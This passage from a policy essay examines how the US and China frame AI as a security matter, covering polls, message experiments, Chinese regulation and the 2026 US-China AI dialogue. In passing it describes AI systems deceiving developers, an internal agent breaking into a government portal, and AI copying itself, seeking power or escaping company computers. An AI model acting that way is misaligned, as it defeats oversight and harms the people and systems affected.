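What the public seems to want depends heavily on whether a poll mentions the trade-offs of leading. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 Americans, of whom 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37% rated it 10. RAND concluded that the public agrees with the administration that the country must win this race. But the question offered no alternative to leadership, so it didn't measure what people would give up for it. RAND also found that people more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried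 about Chinese leadership. Many of them may want the technology's benefits rather than victory over a rival.

In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of 3,488 adults considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead. Another 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not important at all. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% to 34%). Fewer than half of adults gave it that much importance, even though more thought China was ahead (36%) than thought the United States was (12%). RAND and Pew used different scales, so the results don't show that support fell.

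Respondents are more cautious when polls state a trade-off between AI rules and a lead over China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most voters, when forced to choose in April, preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. In 2024, TIME reported similar scepticism about racing China without rules. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll in which guardrails were also more popular than leading China in technology, but a coalition of creative organisations that campaigns on AI commissioned it. Voters who accept a Chinese lead in a poll might feel differently if China actually took the lead.

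*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured preferences indirectly, with a conjoint experiment. People in seven countries, including the United States and China, chose between sets of AI rules that differed in several features at once, which let researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. On average, people preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. The preference for international rules was stronger for military AI than for AI in workplaces or policing. People who saw military AI mainly as a contest between countries would presumably have wanted their own government to keep control of it.

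Most Americans also want to limit what AI may do in war. In Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), 79% wanted a human always to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Among the security professionals, who were asked a different question, 56% backed a ban on lethal autonomy without human authorisation.

### Do messages change minds?

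Polls can show how security framing affects opinion only if they give different messages to randomly chosen groups. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe did this in a survey of 2,000 Americans published in January 2019, long before ChatGPT. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the Center for the Governance of AI, describes the experiment. Everyone first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Three groups then read a short news article, and a fourth did not. Finally, participants said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work with China to avoid the dangers of a race.

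| Message | Argument | Person quoted | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official | Little change |
| Danger of a race | A race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war | Elon Musk | Agreement with military investment fell by 27% |
| Common humanity | A race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, and AI should benefit everyone | Stephen Hawking | Little change |

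The national message may have had little effect because everyone had already read about an arms race. Many people also saw no conflict between military investment and cooperation. Of those who favoured cooperation, 29% also favoured more military investment, and the correlation between support for the two policies was only −0.05. People who read about the danger of a race were more likely to treat the policies as alternatives, which may be why that message worked.

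But this experiment is a weak basis for choosing a frame. With three messages and two policies, it made six comparisons. If these were independent and no message had any effect, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The Musk and Hawking articles gave similar warnings, so the difference between their results might come from the speakers. None of the messages concerned an AI system that escapes human control.

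Other experiments on rivalry with China are only indirectly relevant. *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?* found that messages about a Chinese threat made Democrats and Republicans more assertive on foreign policy to a similar degree. Rivalry can therefore change opinion, but the study was not about AI. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* tested an AI conflict scenario on just 42 people from an online community interested in AI risk. Participants estimated how likely the US and China were to cooperate, not whether they wanted them to.

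The evidence is better for messages that present AI as a danger to humanity. Hoes and Gilardi tested such messages in three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that their warnings of extinction raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about AI's present harms. People can evidently worry about two AI dangers at once, but no published experiment seems to have tested whether they can worry about China and still give misalignment the same attention. A good test would show one group a warning about China and another a warning about an uncontrollable system, then ask both whether to delay a powerful model that had failed a safety test.

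People can be concerned about AI without acting on it politically. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. CFG, a think tank that helped write it, reports a test of messages on 1,063 people and recommends talking about nearer harms, such as those to jobs and relationships. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups whose members rated messages as they heard them. The approach that worked with both conservatives and liberals started with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the attack on Hugging Face and ended with future catastrophe. Misalignment came across as something that had already happened, with no need to mention an AI race. But focus groups are small, and these tests did not compare randomly assigned groups.

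Research on climate messages suggests caution about security language. In an experiment published in 2012, Teresa Myers and colleagues had about 1,100 Americans read an article that presented climate change as a problem for the environment, public health or national security. The health article was the most likely to make readers hopeful. The security article risked angering people who doubted or dismissed climate change, the people campaigners had hoped retired admirals would win over. Politicians who see AI safety as a left-wing cause might react the same way if they suspect that security language is just a new name for it. Voters may be less suspicious, since support for AI guardrails still crosses party lines more than support for climate policy did.

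## How does China's government frame AI as a security matter?

American officials usually name China as the threat when they present AI as a security matter, while Chinese officials treat AI as a source of several dangers, including dependence on foreign technology, unrest at home and systems that escape human control. Chinese government documents discuss loss of control more openly than recent American ones do, mostly as a risk to manage, but the binding rules for Chinese companies largely cover what chatbots may write. In autumn 2026 the two governments agreed to discuss AI risks and open a channel for AI incidents. So far, each country seems to be protecting itself from accidents rather than acting on behalf of humanity.

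### Persuading officials and companies

In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) studied how officials talk about AI and concluded that the central government was securitizing it to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. The central government could not carry out its 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 alone, because provinces and cities spend most of the country's public money and private companies build many of its best AI systems. Zeng traces the appeal of security language to old anxieties about technological weakness, the Communist Party's concern for its own hold on power, and competition between the great powers.

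Many local governments responded to the plan with their own AI strategies and subsidies, which is better evidence that they accepted the security framing than verbal approval would be. But local officials also wanted economic growth and might have funded AI without any talk of security. Zeng's later book gives this doubt some support. According to Forsyth's *Book Review*, it argues that economic priorities drive Chinese AI policy more than security ones do, and that the policy is not a single vision imposed from the top. Forsyth found strong evidence that the policy has many sides but was less persuaded that it lacks unity.

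The article and the book are compatible if security language mainly helps the government win support for an economic programme. The Party also has political reasons to want that programme to succeed. *Artificial Intelligence and China's Authoritarian Governance* (Zeng, 2020) describes the AI plan as a gamble that AI will bring a boom, that society will adjust smoothly, and that the results will show the superiority of the Party's values. The security framing could itself harm China's AI industry by turning the country towards an inward-looking technological nationalism.

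ChatGPT's success gave Chinese officials reasons both to develop AI quickly and to control it. According to *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025), they feared falling behind the United States, and they also feared for official ideology and the Party's rule. Neither fear was about an AI system that people could not stop. Rules that took effect in August 2023 required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and required providers whose services could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment.

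### Who can refuse in a one-party state?

Securitization theory has always been applied to one-party states, since Ole Wæver's leading example was communist Eastern Europe. This helps answer an apparently serious objection to Zeng's approach, which is that a securitizing move needs an audience that could reject it, and Chinese citizens cannot vote their leaders out or criticise them freely.

The Finnish political scientist Juha Vuori answered the objection in a 2008 article that used Chinese cases. He argued that ruling by force alone takes a lot of resources, so even authoritarian leaders need some people to accept their reasons, whether senior Party members, officials or believers in the cause. Leaders may also call something a security matter to deter opponents, justify what they have already done or keep subordinates in line. Claire Wilkinson, who studied Kyrgyzstan, was more doubtful,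 arguing in 2007 that the theory assumes European ideas about state and society and makes events look more orderly than they are.

Vuori's answer suits AI fairly well, because China's central government has good reason to persuade cities and companies as well as give them orders. A city cannot vote against a national plan, but it can collect the subsidy by renaming an ordinary business park an "AI park". Companies can promise to use Chinese chips and keep buying American ones. Recognising extraordinary measures is a harder problem, since censorship and Party control of companies are part of ordinary government in China. It is more useful to look at which agencies handle AI and what they require.

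### One word for safety and security

Xi Jinping introduced the "overall national security" concept in April 2014. It originally covered eleven fields, from territory and the armed forces to culture, the environment and nuclear power. Officials have since added others, including AI. Its top priority is political security, which means protecting the Party's leadership and the socialist system.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a single phrase can cover a robot that injures a worker, a spy who steals a model and a chatbot that criticises the Party. This helps explain why Guo and Zhang found "stability" closest to *anquan* in Chinese AI documents.

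China's concept of national security lets leaders demand both faster AI development and more caution without seeming to contradict themselves. At an April 2025 study session on AI held by the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, Xi called for self-reliance in chips and basic software. He also warned of unprecedented risks and asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Three months earlier, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang had compared safety to a car's brakes, without which nobody can accelerate with confidence. A Chinese official can present worry about loss of control as part of national security, while an American official who raises it may seem to be helping China.

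But under this concept, some dangers also rank above others. Suppose one chatbot gives an accurate account of the 1989 Tiananmen protests, and another avoids every forbidden subject but deceives its developers about what it is doing. Only the second is clearly misaligned, but a regulator whose main duty is political security will probably catch the first one sooner.

### Loss of control as a risk

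The fullest official treatment of loss of control over AI is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2024. The committee warned that AI systems might one day obtain outside resources, copy themselves, seek power and try to take control from people. The second version, published in September 2025, treated loss of control as a threat to human survival and made preventing it one of its guiding principles.

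The proposed remedies are much milder than the warning. The second version sorts risks into those from the technology itself, those from its use and the risks to society that result, and it recommends grading and monitoring them. This approach is riskification in Olaf Corry's sense, since the committee names no enemy to defeat.

Emergency planning comes closer to treating AI as a threat. In February 2025 the Party and the government revised the national emergency plan, which covers events such as earthquakes and epidemics, to include AI security. The plan still treats AI as a possible source of accidents rather than attacks by a hostile state. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, also commit the state in general terms to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks.

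The framework is guidance, and companies can ignore much of it, but in practice they have to prepare for the assessment of public chatbots. The 2024 technical standard for this assessment calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and lists 31 risks in five groups: political content, discrimination, commercial violations, people's rights, and answers too unreliable for specialised uses. None of the groups covers AI systems deceiving their developers or escaping their control.

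China has a system for checking models before the public can use them, whereas American reviews are formally voluntary. Regulators could add misalignment tests to this system if they found people able to run them. However, the 2023 rules do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal model, so a Chinese equivalent could also escape notice.

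### How the two framings differ

| | United States since 2025 | China |
|---|---|---|
| Named threat | China, thieves and people who misuse AI | Foreign pressure, politically harmful content, misuse and uncontrolled AI |
| Referent object | The nation and its lead in AI | The Party's rule and social stability; in some documents, humanity |
| Main measures | Export controls, classified hacking tests and fast military adoption | Technological self-reliance, checks on public chatbots, risk monitoring and emergency planning |

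The Chinese and US governments both use security to justify building more AI, and neither requires tests for misalignment before a model's release. They differ most clearly on loss of control, which Chinese security policy recognises as a low-priority concern, while President Trump has called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

China also has a strategic reason to call for restraint. A country with fewer advanced chips gains from any limit that slows the leading country, much as the Soviet Union would have gained in 1946 if the United States had destroyed its atomic bombs first. Chinese warnings may still be sincere, since Xi's remarks to the Politburo were meant for his own officials rather than for diplomatic effect. China would show its sincerity more convincingly by accepting inspections of its AI developers than by making further calls for cooperation.

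### A ship, a chatbot and a hotline

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN reported on 18 September that the claim had come from an AI system (Lillis and Cohen 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

According to CNN reporting summarized in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot drew on public information and classified intercepts, and got the cargo wrong. The analyst had AI rewrite this answer in the military's usual report format, which made it look like conventional intelligence. Military aircraft had taken off and armed personnel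 were preparing to board when officials checked the underlying evidence and stopped the operation. One source told CNN the episode "almost started a war". CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying.

In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) complains that politicians and the press were too focused on rogue AI to notice this danger, which arose under direct human supervision. He is right that the chatbot did not need bad aims or independence from its operators to bring two nuclear powers close to a clash. But the case does not make misalignment less serious, because a deceptive system could just as easily mislead officers who accept a polished report without checking it.

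Xi arrived in Washington five days after CNN's story. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that he urged AI safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. The two governments then described the same agreement in different words. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents. The White House, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and claimed that both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, though the Chinese list used only "AI".

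The missing details matter more than the disagreement about the name. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. A false report about a ship might belong there, or in the separate agreement on crisis communication the two militaries promised to conclude, but an AI agent that escaped from a company's computers would not obviously belong in either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend after CNN's story appeared, but the Chinese list does not mention the ship, so the timing only suggests a connection.

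### Different accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi proposed that the two countries coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account mentions no reply from Trump on AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation.

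The next day Bessent described a more definite agreement. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account includes no such agreement. Bessent's wording also shifted, from "any military decisions" to "major" military operations. An AI system that chose a single target might break the broader rule but not the narrower one. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

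Even the broader rule would not have prevented the mistake about the ship. People were involved throughout, from the analyst who asked the question to the crews on their way to the ship. A check of the evidence stopped the operation, so a useful agreement would have to specify what the responsible person must verify before acting.

Rivalry continued alongside the talks. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including access through overseas data centres. Bessent praised the agreement but, in the same interview, called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug between the leaders and unresolved disputes over chips and export controls.

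### Shared danger or separate interests?

Xi's call for human control comes closest of these statements to humanity securitization. He named AI, rather than a rival, as the source of danger and asked the United States to cooperate. But in the published account, he did not present AI as a threat to humanity's survival or ask for extraordinary measures, and Trump did not publicly accept the argument. Nathan Sears thought a warning about humanity could succeed only if the great powers agreed to act on it, and an agreement to hold talks falls well short of that.

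Parallel national interests explain the September agreement better. Each government wants to avoid a war that starts with a computer's mistake, and can want this while competing with the other. National interest was also a major reason for the biological weapons ban, so it is a respectable basis for an agreement. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is still mostly a statement of intent, since the two governments have not published a common text or a way to check compliance.

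These arrangements cover misalignment only if the governments decide that it counts as an incident. The most useful next step would be a rule requiring each government to warn the other when one of its developers loses control of an AI system that could reach foreign computers. Such a warning would be embarrassing and might reveal how capable the system was, so sending one would show that a government considered the system more dangerous than giving its rival an advantage.
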